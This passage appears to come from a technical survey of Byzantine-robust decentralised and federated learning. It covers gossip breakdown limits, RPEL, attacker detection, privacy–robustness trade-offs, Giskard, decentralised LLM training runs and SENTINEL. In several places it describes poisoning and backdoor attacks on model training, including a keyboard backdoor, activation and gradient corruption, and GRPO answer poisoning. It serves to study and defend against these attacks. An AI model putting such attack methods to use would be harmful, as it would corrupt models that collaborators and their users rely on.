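*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) extends the one-third limit to any graph. It replaces the number of attackers with b, the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest participant has (or the total weight of the links to them, if links have different weights). It replaces the number of honest participants with μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the graph, which measures how hard that part is to split. On a complete graph, μ₂ equals the number of honest participants.

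They call a method robust if it always leaves honest participants closer, on average, to the true average of the honest values than they were before. If 2b ≥ μ₂, no method can guarantee this for every graph with those values of b and μ₂. The smallest example is the earlier dissensus attack on two honest participants with the values 2 and 4, where b = 1 and μ₂ = 2. Clipping all differences to 2 doesn't help, because the attacker's pull on each honest participant still cancels the pull of its honest neighbour. Neither honest participant can tell which of its two neighbours is honest, and the two never agree.

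Their own rule, CS₊, sets the clipping radius to the 2b-th largest distance between a participant and its neighbours. In the state-override example with b = 1, the distances are 22 and 2, so the radius is 2, the same value that the theory behind ClippedGossip gives. Participants need to know an upper limit on how many of their neighbours are malicious, but not which ones.

| Rule | Proven to work if | Attackers tolerated among 16 on a complete graph |
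|---|---|---|
| Any possible rule | No guarantee if 2b ≥ μ₂ | 5 at most |
| CS₊ | 4b < μ₂ | 3 |
| Dropping the b most distant neighbours | 8b < μ₂ | 1 |
| ClippedGossip with the theoretical radius | 8b < μ₂ | 1 |

The condition for ClippedGossip in this table comes from the new analysis. Gaucher and colleagues describe the constant in the original condition as large, which made the original guarantee much weaker on big sparse graphs. They leave open whether a practical rule can close the gap between 4b and 2b. The tolerance of CS₊ also halves if participants don't wait for late messages.

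The 2b limit helps explain an earlier result from Raynal and colleagues, who found that clipping only delayed a takeover on a torus of nine participants with one attacker. Without the attacker, that torus has an algebraic connectivity (μ₂) of 2. The attacker's neighbours each have one malicious neighbour, so b is 1, 2b equals μ₂, and the graph is just outside any such guarantee. The limit is a worst case, though, and some graphs can withstand more attackers than it suggests.

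### The error that remains when data differ

Even when all these conditions hold, training does not reach the best model if honest participants have different data. An attacker can behave like an honest participant with unusual records, and no aggregation rule can distinguish the two using only their updates.

He and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient, which should approach zero as training settles, can stay as high as order δ_max ζ² / γ². Here ζ² measures how far honest participants' gradients lie from their common average. On a complete graph, γ is 1 and the remaining error is of the same order as with a server. On a graph where γ is 0.1, the bound is 100 times higher, ignoring constants. Gaucher and colleagues showed that several averaging steps between training steps reduce this error but increase traffic.

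El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable, however long training runs. With delayed messages, no method can guarantee a final gradient smaller than about 2f/h times K. Here f is the number of malicious participants, h is the number of honest ones, and K is the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients at the same parameters. With ten participants, one of them malicious, this limit is 22% of K, or 11% if all messages arrive on time.

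The rules can also harm honest participants with unusual data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that these methods may discard minorities because they filter out outliers. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may look like an attacker to its neighbours, and the group would lose the kind of records it has least of.

### Attacks designed for these rules

Crude attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a trimming rule removes a badly designed malicious update, so training looks as if there were no attackers. In their tests, the attackers therefore sent each recipient a different message and searched for the size of distortion that would move that recipient's result furthest under its aggregation rule. The tests used four ways of choosing the direction of the distortion.

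Two of these attacks came from federated learning. A Little Is Enough shifts updates along the standard deviation of the honest ones, so the shift is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Fall of Empires pushes against the honest average. The other two attacks use the graph. The dissensus attack is designed to do the most damage in the next averaging step. Spectral heterogeneity, which is new, is designed to do damage over a longer period. It finds the division of the graph into two parts with the weakest connection between them, where disagreement takes longest to fade. The attackers then push everyone in one part one way and everyone in the other part the opposite way.

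One experiment tested digit recognition with two groups of 13 honest participants, each linked to everyone in their own group and to eight members of the other. The algebraic connectivity of this honest network is 16, so no rule is guaranteed to work once each participant has eight malicious neighbours, even though each has 20 honest ones. The spectral heterogeneity attack did more damage than the dissensus or A Little Is Enough attacks to ClippedGossip, trimming and IOS, a method that repeatedly removes the most suspicious neighbour, while CS₊ held up well.

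Each training experiment ran only once, so small differences between the rules mean little. On CIFAR-10, the two graph attacks did not always lower accuracy on new photographs, even when they raised the training error. The attackers adapted the size of their distortions to CS₊ but not the direction, so an attack that optimises both might do more damage.

### New random neighbours every round

All the methods for sparse graphs described so far depend on where the attackers are in the graph. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) avoids this dependence with RPEL, a method that does not use a fixed graph. After each training step, each participant requests the models of s randomly chosen others and combines them with its own using nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean.

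Under RPEL, participants request models and don't accept unsolicited ones, so attackers can only send a model to a participant that happens to pick them. If attackers could send models to anyone, they could reach every honest participant in every round.

Redrawing the neighbours each round keeps anyone from staying surrounded by attackers, but it also gives everyone many chances of a bad round. With 20% attackers and fifteen neighbours, a participant has a 0.4% chance of drawing a malicious majority in each round, so over 200 rounds more than half of the honest participants would face one. A single such round may be enough for attackers to replace a participant's model. El Mrini and colleagues therefore choose s so that, with high probability, no honest participant ever picks too many attackers. The largest share of attackers that any honest participant is likely to face, which they call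 the effective adversarial fraction, must stay below one half.

| Task | Participants | Attackers | Neighbours per round | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10 | 15 | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 6 | 15 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 43% |

In all three settings, the models withstood the sign flipping (reversing the updates), Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough attacks, with each attacker able to see the honest updates before responding. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to 75%, about the same as when every participant communicated with all 19 others. RPEL was also more robust than methods that used fixed random graphs with the same amount of traffic, particularly when participants had few neighbours, and its worst-performing participant did better.

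The required number of neighbours grows only logarithmically with the network's size. In a simulation of the sampling alone, with 100,000 participants and 10% attackers, 30 neighbours were enough to give every participant an honest majority over 200 rounds. A binomial calculation for the same setting gives about a 6% chance that at least one participant would face a malicious majority. The proven formula is much more conservative and would require over 600 neighbours here, even at 90% confidence.

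RPEL places no limit on what attackers know or send. It allows honest participants' data to differ as long as the difference between their gradients is bounded, though some error then remains, as with the other methods. Its assumptions about the network are strong. Every participant must be able to reach every other about equally easily, keep to a common clock and choose neighbours uniformly from the full list of members. Participants also have to know roughly how many attackers there are. An attacker who can add fake members to the list raises its share of every sample. With 100 participants and fifteen neighbours each, the guarantee already fails with more than ten attackers.

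### Finding the attackers and cutting them off

Robust rules leave an error because participants keep averaging with neighbours that may be malicious. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead use a three-phase method to try to identify the attackers, drop the links to them and then train normally.

1. In the warm-up, participants train for a while with an existing robust rule, until their models are close together.
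2. In the detection phase, they each split some unused data into two halves and compute a gradient on each half. They send both gradients to their neighbours, who decide whom to drop.
3. In the optimisation phase, they train with plain averaging over the remaining links. They rescale their gradients to correct for the fact that one participant may drop another who doesn't drop it in return.

The detection test subtracts a robust average of the neighbourhood's first gradients from each of a neighbour's two gradients, then takes the inner product of the two differences, after optional scaling. For an honest neighbour, the differences are mostly random noise from separate data, so the inner product is about as likely to be negative as positive. For a malicious neighbour whose gradients are off in a consistent direction, the inner product is large and positive.

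Participants can also use this symmetry to estimate how many honest neighbours a given threshold would wrongly exclude. Suppose six neighbours score above 10 and one scores below −10. Then about one of the six, or 17%, is probably honest. Participants choose the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 20%. The test does not require an assumption about the exact distribution of the scores, so it can be used for models with many parameters.

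If all the attackers are gone and the honest participants still form a connected graph, the remaining error disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that training then converges at the same rate as it would without attackers, up to constants. They tested this with 150 participants, 20% of them malicious, on a random graph where each pair had a 50% chance of being linked, so each participant had about 75 neighbours. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits for the honest participants' average model, or for the largest connected group once detection has removed links. BALANCE is the defence described earlier, in which participants ignore models too different from their own.

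| Attack | No defence | IOS | IOS, then detection | BALANCE | BALANCE, then detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on images that are mostly noise | 65.0% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| Gradients with a large random shift | 37.3% | 76.3% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Reversed gradients | 10.4% | 10.9% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% |

Detection found all the attackers in these tests, but it also excluded honest participants. They usually made up between 4% and 22% of those excluded, and 40% in one case. In the dense graph, participants could lose some honest links without much harm, but this would be harder for a participant with only four neighbours. The improvement over BALANCE was also small in two of the three attacks, and on pictures of clothing it was about one percentage point or less in all three. IOS did badly partly because it needs an exact count of malicious neighbours.

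The main restriction is that all honest participants must draw their data from the same distribution. If hospitals treat different kinds of patients, their gradients also differ in consistent directions, and the test would tend to flag them as attackers. The method also assumes that attackers stand out clearly and make up less than half of the network. In simulations, the test missed some attackers whose models were close to the honest ones, and it became less reliable once attackers made up 30% of the network.

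The test also runs only once, after 30 or 100 of the 500 rounds in these experiments. An attacker who behaves honestly until then would pass, and the other participants would then use plain averaging, which leaves them with no defence. Repeating the test would make this attack harder, but each test requires participants to send their neighbours readable gradients and the parameters used to compute them, which is all the information required for gradient inversion.

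## Obtaining privacy and robustness together

Secure aggregation and noise protect participants from curious neighbours, while robust aggregation protects them from malicious ones. A group that may contain both needs both protections, but each protection weakens the other.

### How the protections conflict

A robust rule compares individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If three honest neighbours send 1, 2 and 3 and a malicious one sends 394, the receiver learns only that the total is 400. It may suspect an attack, but it cannot tell whose update to leave out, and it would not notice a less extreme false update.

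Noise leaves each update readable but makes honest updates differ more, so malicious ones are harder to spot. In the earlier example, the honest values 2, 3, 4 and 7 had a variance of 3.5, and (f, κ)-robustness limits a rule's squared error to κ times that variance. If the participants add noise with a standard deviation of 10, the variance rises to 78.5 on average, and the limit becomes 22 times as high. An attacker's value of 20 then no longer stands out.

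Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, analysed this effect on a graph without a server. Their participants clip their gradients, take a training step, add Gaussian noise to the model and send it to their neighbours, who combine what they receive with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or IOS. The error that comes from defending against attackers grows with the noise. How fast it grows depends partly on a constant ρ, which limits how far the rule's result can lie from a weighted average of the honest models:

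distance from the honest average ≤ ρ × distance from that average to the furthest honest model.

If ρ is zero, the rule works as if there were no attackers, so noise adds no more error than it would without them. Otherwise, noise pushes the furthest honest model further out, which lets attackers distort the result more. The error also depends on how unevenly the rule weights honest participants, so Ye and colleagues recommend choosing rules with a small ρ and nearly even weights.

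Clipping towards one's own model can increase the leakage directly. In the earlier echo example, the victim had the value 10 and its four neighbours had 8, so a plain average gave 8.4. With a clipping radius of 1, the average is 9.2. This leaves the victim three times as far from its neighbours as plain averaging would, even though nobody has attacked it, and its next update reveals more about its own data.

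Pasquini and colleagues tested this by running their echo attack, with and without clipping, on a torus of 36 participants who trained on CIFAR-10. Clipping tended to strengthen the attack. It weakens the echo in a single round (if the attacker sends 18, the victim ends up at 9.6 instead of 10.4), but it also limits the influence of honest neighbours in every round, which probably matters more over a whole run. With a clipping radius close to zero, participants are effectively training alone, and the attacker gains little from echoing because each model already reflects only its owner's data.

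### The limit under local noise

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some of this conflict is unavoidable if participants add noise to their own updates. In their setting, n participants hold m records each and communicate only with a curious server. Up to f participants are malicious, the model has d parameters, and G² measures how much honest participants' gradients differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the training error of any method is at least

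d / (ε² n m²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε² m²) + (f/n) · G².

The d term comes from privacy alone, and the G² term comes from robustness alone. The middle term appears only when a group wants both.

The middle term arises because robustness can give one participant's data more influence on the result. Suppose ten participants want the average of their numbers, and up to three may be malicious. Six hold +1, three hold −1, and the tenth could hold either.

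- If the tenth holds +1, there are seven +1s and three −1s. The honest average may lie anywhere between 1/7 (if three attackers hold +1) and 1 (if they hold −1), and the safest answer is the midpoint, 4/7.
- If the tenth holds −1, there are six +1s and four −1s. The honest average may then lie anywhere between −1/7 and 5/7, and the safest answer is the midpoint, 2/7.

The tenth participant changes the answer by 2/7, or about 0.29, whereas it could change a plain average by only 0.2. Hiding a larger influence takes more noise. The proof fixes everyone else's data in this way, then applies a known limit on how accurately a private method can report the average of one dataset.

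Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) point out in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that, for a fixed error, the share of malicious participants a method can tolerate scales with ε², so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. They also cite an experiment in which two malicious phones out of 20,000 planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time in a keyboard model, despite secure aggregation and noise.

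The middle term is f/d times the privacy term, so it is tiny for a neural network with millions of parameters. But only an unusually good aggregation rule achieves this error. The proven error for the median has an extra factor of d in the middle term, making that term f times the privacy term. With ten malicious participants, the joint error could therefore be ten times the error from privacy alone.

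The 2023 proof uses a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which avoids this factor. It averages the group of n − f updates whose spread in its worst direction is smallest. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it adds much less to the spread in any one direction than to the total. However, for 100 participants with ten attackers, SMEA has to compare about 17 trillion groups, and the computation for each grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The original experiments used seven participants and a model with 69 parameters. A later rule, CAF, avoids the search through groups, but its computation still grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat efficiency as a third goal that competes with privacy and robustness.

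The proof assumes a server, but the limit should also apply to decentralised learning with local noise, because a server could relay the same messages between participants. The limit does not apply if everyone trusts the server to add the noise. In that case, earlier research found that achieving privacy helps achieve robustness and vice versa, since both require limiting each participant's influence on the result.

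Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, analyse a method that combines robust aggregation, clipping and local noise. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs does not require gradients of limited size, a condition that even simple models can violate. Their error bound still has a term that grows with both the noise and the share of attackers. The method also needs a server, and they tested it only on handwritten digits.

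### Noise and performance on new data

The limit above concerns error on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) instead studied the generalisation error, which is the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Noise usually narrows this gap because it keeps the model from memorising examples. With malicious participants and a server that uses SMEA, they found that a little noise widens the gap and a lot of noise narrows it.

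The attack in their proof explains why. The malicious participants behave harmlessly at first while they collect the honest participants' noisy gradients. They then run membership inference on one record and send updates that depend on the result and are as extreme as the rule will accept. The final model then depends heavily on that record, which is what happens when a model generalises badly. More noise makes the rule accept more extreme updates, so the damage grows in proportion to the noise. Beyond a certain level, the noise defeats the membership inference and the damage shrinks.

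Ignoring constants, the turning point is where ε equals √ln(1/δ), or about 3.4 for δ = 0.00001. Boudou and colleagues note that in practice people usually choose weaker privacy than this, in the range where extra noise makes generalisation worse. In experiments with seven participants, one to three of them malicious, the gap rose and then fell on artificial data and handwritten digits. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but harder to interpret. A model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data, so a small gap under heavy noise does not mean that the model is good.

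### Computing a robust rule on hidden updates

These limits apply when participants add noise before anyone combines their updates. A group could avoid much of the conflict by running a robust rule on updates that nobody can read and adding noise only to the result. Secure multi-party computation makes this possible by letting several parties jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's inputs.

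A common way to do this is secret sharing. To share the number 7 among four people, someone picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each person one value of 7 + 3x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. These shares are 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two people can reconstruct the line and recover 7, but one share alone is consistent with every possible secret (real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around to ensure this). If someone else shares the number 5 with a slope of 2, the shares are 7, 9, 11 and 13. Each person then adds their two shares, giving 17, 22, 27 and 32, which lie on the line 12 + 5x. They now hold shares of the sum, 12, without having seen either number. Using a curve of higher degree raises the number of people needed to reconstruct the secret.

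Additions are cheap, but multiplications and comparisons require the parties to exchange more messages. This makes most robust rules expensive, because they have to sort values or measure distances. Two earlier protocols without a server accept this cost in different ways:

- **All participants compute.** *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024) proposes SecureDL, which compares the direction of each hidden update with that of the receiving participant's model. It excludes updates whose similarity score falls below a threshold, and the scores themselves stay hidden.
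- **One committee computes.** In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023), participants choose a committee with an honest majority and send each member a share of their updates. The committee runs a robust rule on the shares and sends everyone the result.

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) object in *GISKARD* that, in both designs, each computing participant's traffic grows at least in proportion to the size of the network. They add that SecureDL's filter has no formal guarantee of robustness, and that neither protocol adds noise, so the resulting model can still leak training data.

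### How Giskard finds a median

Giskard, published in June 2026, spreads the work over many small committees. It finds a median by counting, without sorting. Participants answer only whether their value is at or below a given number, and the answers narrow down the median by binary search, which halves the range each time.

With the values 2, 3, 4 and 7 again, one attacker and a range of 0 to 8, the first question is whether each participant's value is at or below 4. Three honest participants say yes, which is a majority of five, so the median is between 0 and 4. The next questions are about 2 and then 3. If the attacker always says no, both get fewer than three yeses, and the search converges to 4. If the attacker always says yes, the question about 3 gets three yeses, and the search converges to 3. The attacker can change each count by only one, however extreme a value it wants to send.

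The number of questions is the base-2 logarithm of the range divided by the precision. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 1/1024, this is log₂(2,048), or 11 questions for each parameter.

Before training, the participants agree on a random string, which a public formula turns into a tree of committees. All n participants are leaves, and the committees above them have a number of members proportional to log n. For each question, the following happens:

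1. Participants compare their own parameters with the numbers in question and record each answer as 1 or 0. They send shares of the answers to their local committee.
2. The committee checks each hidden answer b by computing b × (1 − b), which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. An attacker who sends 50 gets −2,450, and the committee replaces that answer with 0.
3. The committee adds up its shares and passes new shares of this partial count to the committee above, which adds up the counts from several committees.
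4. The committee at the top jointly generates noise, adds it to the total and reveals only the noisy count. This determines the next question, which the committees pass back down the tree.

All parameters go through these steps in parallel. Individual answers stay hidden as long as fewer than a quarter of each committee is malicious. Because each total covers the whole network, there are no neighbourhood sums to subtract from one another. If no noise is added and a quarter of the participants are malicious, the median differs from the honest participants' average by at most 1.7 standard deviations plus half the precision.

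Noise uses up part of this tolerance, because an error in a count does the same damage whether it comes from noise or lies. The noise also grows with the square root of the number of questions, and every question in the run counts because Giskard protects a participant's whole dataset. For a model with 100,000 parameters, 100 rounds of training, ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 6,000. That is 0.6% of a network of a million participants, but half of a network of 12,000. Strong privacy for large models is therefore realistic only in very large networks.

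### What it costs

Touat and colleagues measured the building blocks in a working program and used the results to calculate the traffic in networks of up to a million participants. They did not run a network of that size. The table shows the busiest participant's traffic with a million participants, and how many times higher it would be with a single committee. The committee sizes are rough estimates from a standard probability bound, chosen so that a given committee has a one in a trillion chance of having too many attackers.

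| Malicious participants | Members per committee | Busiest participant in Giskard | Saving over a single committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | – | 722 times |
| 5% | 120 | 146 GB | 310 times |
| 10% | 300 | 1.99 TB | over 100 times |
| 20% | 3,800 | 3,090 TB | 14 times |

The near thousandfold saving therefore applies when attackers are rare. As their share approaches a quarter, each committee must be larger to stay below that limit, and there is less to gain from having many committees. In networks of around 100 participants, the three designs have about the same overhead.

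The absolute figures are a much bigger problem than the comparison suggests, because they cover the median of a single parameter with ten questions. At 1 gigabit per second, 1.99 TB takes more than four hours to transfer. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one training round for a model with only 1,000 parameters would occupy the busiest participant's connection for about six months. Nearly 90% of this traffic comes from generating the noise jointly, so reducing the traffic from that step would help most. Giskard shows how to spread the work, but it currently needs far too much communication for training neural networks.

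### Accuracy under attack

The accuracy tests simulated Giskard's median without the cryptography. The first test had 25 malicious participants out of 100 and no privacy noise. The table shows the best accuracy reached during training under the Fall of Empires attack. The simulated attackers could see all honest updates, which they can't do in Giskard.

| Task | How participants' data differed | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
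|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Hardly at all | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Moderately | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Extremely | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardly at all | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moderately | 21% | 26% | 59% |

In the extreme case, about half of the participants had at least three quarters of their images from a single digit. Giskard's median does as well as the trimmed mean in most of these cases, but both do much worse than CAF, which copes best when participants' data differ. Giskard could not simply use CAF, because the committees would have to calculate spread repeatedly on hidden values, which takes too much computation.

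The comparison reverses when noise is added. In a second simulation, 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, trained on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with data that differed moderately between participants. Giskard's median, with noise added to the counts, was more accurate than local noise followed by either the median or CAF in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. When attackers reversed their updates, its accuracy stayed near 91%, about 56 percentage points above both alternatives at ε = 10 and 3 points above them at ε = 100. Under the Fall of Empires attack at ε = 100, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for the median, both with local noise. These results support adding noise after aggregation, but the formal privacy guarantee is very weak at ε = 10 and practically meaningless at ε = 100.

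### Whether this is still serverless

No single operator in Giskard can read updates or choose what to send back, and the participants generate the random string for the committees without a trusted third party. But Giskard resembles federated learning more than gossip averaging, because everyone contributes to one global median and receives the same model, and the committees together act as a server. The committees also make the network depend on several conditions that a server would normally ensure.

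Messages must arrive within a known time, and everyone must use the same range, precision and privacy level. Participants also need verified identities, so someone has to decide who gets one. In a network of 1,000 honest participants, 334 fake identities are enough to exceed the limit of a quarter. Participants must therefore trust the issuer nearly as much as they would a server operator, although an honest issuer never handles any updates.

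The security proof also assumes that attackers choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. The tree stays the same throughout training, and participants know who sits on their committees. If 10% of participants are malicious, a committee of 300 has about 30 attackers on average, and 75 members together can reconstruct its secrets. Someone who bribed or hacked another 45 members during training, out of a million participants, could read the answers of everyone who reports to that committee. Drawing new committees regularly would make this harder, but participants would have to repeat the set-up each time.

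A small consortium has less need for these measures. Ten hospitals already know who the members are, and a tree of committees would not reduce their work because each committee would include almost everyone. All ten could run the secure computation together, as in SecureDL, but a protocol with Giskard's limit of a quarter malicious members would then tolerate only two.

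## Training language models among strangers

Hospitals that train a model together want to keep their records private. People who pool computers over the internet to train a language model have less need for privacy, because the training text usually comes from public web pages, but they lack computing power. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta used 16,384 data-centre chips to train its Llama 3 405B model, and very few organisations can buy or rent that many. Academics and start-ups have therefore proposed combining scattered machines, according to the survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026).

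When strangers train a language model together, the main concern is whether they can trust each other's results, because each participant builds on what the others compute. Some may send junk to collect payment without doing the work, and others may want to damage the model.

### Four public runs

The projects call their training decentralised mainly because the computers belong to different owners in different places. A central party usually keeps some control.

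| Run | Parameters | Participants | Who could join | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines | Approved participants | Admission |
| Consilience, on Nous Research's Psyche network (2025) | 40 billion | – | Approved participants | Admission |
| Covenant-72B, by Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70 over the run, about 17 per round | Anyone with enough hardware | Choice of updates |
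| Pluralis-8B, by Pluralis Research (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines | Anyone whose machine passed the checks | Admission, averaging, and the first and last parts of the model |

According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate Psyche's training runs "with no human intermediary". But people still decided who took part. In its launch post, *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company planned to screen computer providers centrally at first and open the network over time. Its partner LambdaClass writes in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that some machines act as witnesses, checking the results they receive.

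*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the four runs. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, so few hobbyists could have joined. Participants trained the whole model on their own share of the text for about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Compression cut each update from 288 GB to roughly 2 GB. Everyone then averaged the same selected updates and started the next round from the same model, as in federated averaging.

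A validator selected the updates using Gauntlet, software that runs on the Bittensor blockchain. Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates by measuring the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying each one. If the error fell from 2.50 to 2.48, for example, the participant earned credit. An update that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender earned a negative score, which discouraged copying. The software also scaled updates to the median size, so nobody could dominate the average by sending very large values. A backdoor would probably pass the error test, which used only ordinary text.

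Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6%, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. The newsletter Import AI, in *ImportAI 449* (2026), judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The run had up to 20 contributors per round with eight chips each, or around 160 chips in total. Meta used about 100 times as many for Llama 3 405B, though of an older type. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center also found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

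The blockchain did not remove every central power either. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, complaining among other things that the network had suspended rewards for its projects, according to the Value The Markets news report *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token*.

Pluralis-8B came closer to ordinary people lending their computers. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, mostly with consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data-centre baseline. But Avraham and colleagues state that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis ran an admission service that tested each machine's speed and connection, checked that it was running unmodified software and assigned it a part of the model. The company's own machines did all the averaging and held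 copies of every part, so the company could assemble the whole model, which no contributor had.

### One model in pieces

Covenant's participants each held a complete model. Consumer graphics cards have too little memory for that, so Pluralis divided its model into seven consecutive stages, each a group of layers. For each batch of text, every stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next one, and the last stage computes the error. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each stage uses them to adjust its parameters. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism.

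Medians, clipping and the other robust rules compare several versions of the same quantity, which a pipeline doesn't provide. Suppose stage 1 doubles a number, stage 2 adds 1 and stage 3 multiplies by 3. An input of 2 becomes 4, then 5, then 15. The median of these three numbers is meaningless because each comes from a different step of the calculation. Several machines usually hold copies of the same stage, but they process different text, so their activations differ even when all participants are honest.

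If the machine at stage 1 sends −4 instead of 4, the honest machines after it send −3 and −9. Their results are wrong even though both did their work correctly, and a check at the end of the pipeline could wrongly identify either of them as the source. The corrupted activations also make the computed error wrong, so every stage receives wrong gradients. A machine that corrupts only gradients affects the stages before it.

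Machines with copies of the same stage regularly average their parameters (in Pluralis-8B, 5% of the parameters every 20 steps). Robust rules such as a median or clipping could still limit the effect of a bad contribution to that average.

### Verifying each stage

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, also at Pluralis, check what passes between the stages. They route all activations and gradients through trusted machines called verifiers, which keep a running average of what each stage normally sends:

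m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · (average of the stage's current messages).

With β = 0.9, if the running average for one value is 10 and the machines now average 12, the new running average is 10.2. The verifier measures how far each message lies from the running average in four ways, including the typical difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It flags a machine if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent ones. Suppose the recent distances have a median of 4 and the middle half lie between 3 and 5. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance that differs from the median by at least 1.5 × (5 − 3) = 3, so 7 or more, or 1 or less. In practice, it adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.

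A machine is banned after exceeding the limit five times, or immediately if it exceeds the limit a hundredfold. After a violation, the verifier tells later verifiers to ignore the resulting errors, so that honest machines aren't blamed for them. It also sends the affected machines the running average of the gradients, so training continues without alerting the attacker.

The researchers summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of banned machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that were banned. If 10 machines are malicious and the system bans 12, 9 of them malicious, these shares are 75% and 90%, and F1 is 82%. The table compares the final error with the error of the same model trained without attackers, where the researchers report it.

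| Model and machines | Attacks | F1 score | Error with attack and defence | Error without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 128 machines | 12 activation attacks, one at a time | 88–100% | 3.81–3.84 | 3.82 |
| The same | 12 gradient attacks, one at a time | 0% for four, 86–100% for the rest | 3.82–3.99 | 3.82 |
| The same | Mixed | 88% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| 0.6 billion, 256 machines | Four activation attacks, one at a time | 41–100% | 3.90–3.98 | – |
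| 1.2 billion, 64 machines | Four activation attacks, one at a time | 0–100% | 3.72–3.77 | – |
| 4 billion, 176 machines | Mixed activation attacks | 80% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues report a headline F1 score of more than 90%, which holds for most single attacks on the small model but not for the mixed attacks or the largest model. The attacks the defence missed did limited damage, so it is better than some of its low scores suggest. Without verification, the worst activation attack raised the error to 11.8, while the four gradient attacks that went completely undetected raised it to between 3.89 and 3.99. At an error of 3.82, the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely options, and at 3.99 the equivalent number is 54. The researchers proved that an attacker who stays below the detection limit can push the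 result away from a good solution only by an amount proportional to that limit.

This theorem covers only damage to the model's general performance, so an undetected attacker might still plant a backdoor. The researchers list backdoors, membership inference and people who collect rewards for little work as threats they did not test. They did test an attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average, and the verifiers caught it every time, but other adaptive attacks might do better.

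The method also needs quite favourable conditions. In the experiments, all machines were honest for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, while the verifiers learned what was normal. The machines at the first and last stages were always honest, as in Pluralis-8B, and fewer than half of the machines at any stage were malicious. The single-attack tests met this last condition by making exactly two of the eight machines at each stage malicious. But if 32 attackers among 128 machines landed at random on 16 stages, the chance that at least one stage would have four or more of them would be above 80%. More machines per stage would lower this risk.

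Each verifier costs about 15 cents an hour on a rented computer, compared with $1.21 for a machine that does the training. But the organiser has to run the verifiers, and they have access to everything that passes between the stages. The organiser therefore has the same role in protecting integrity as the server in federated learning.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks whether each final answer is right, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Participants can share this work by exchanging only the written answers, which are much smaller than model updates. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way over the internet in 2025.

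Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested attacks on a common version called GRPO, which scores each answer against the others to the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

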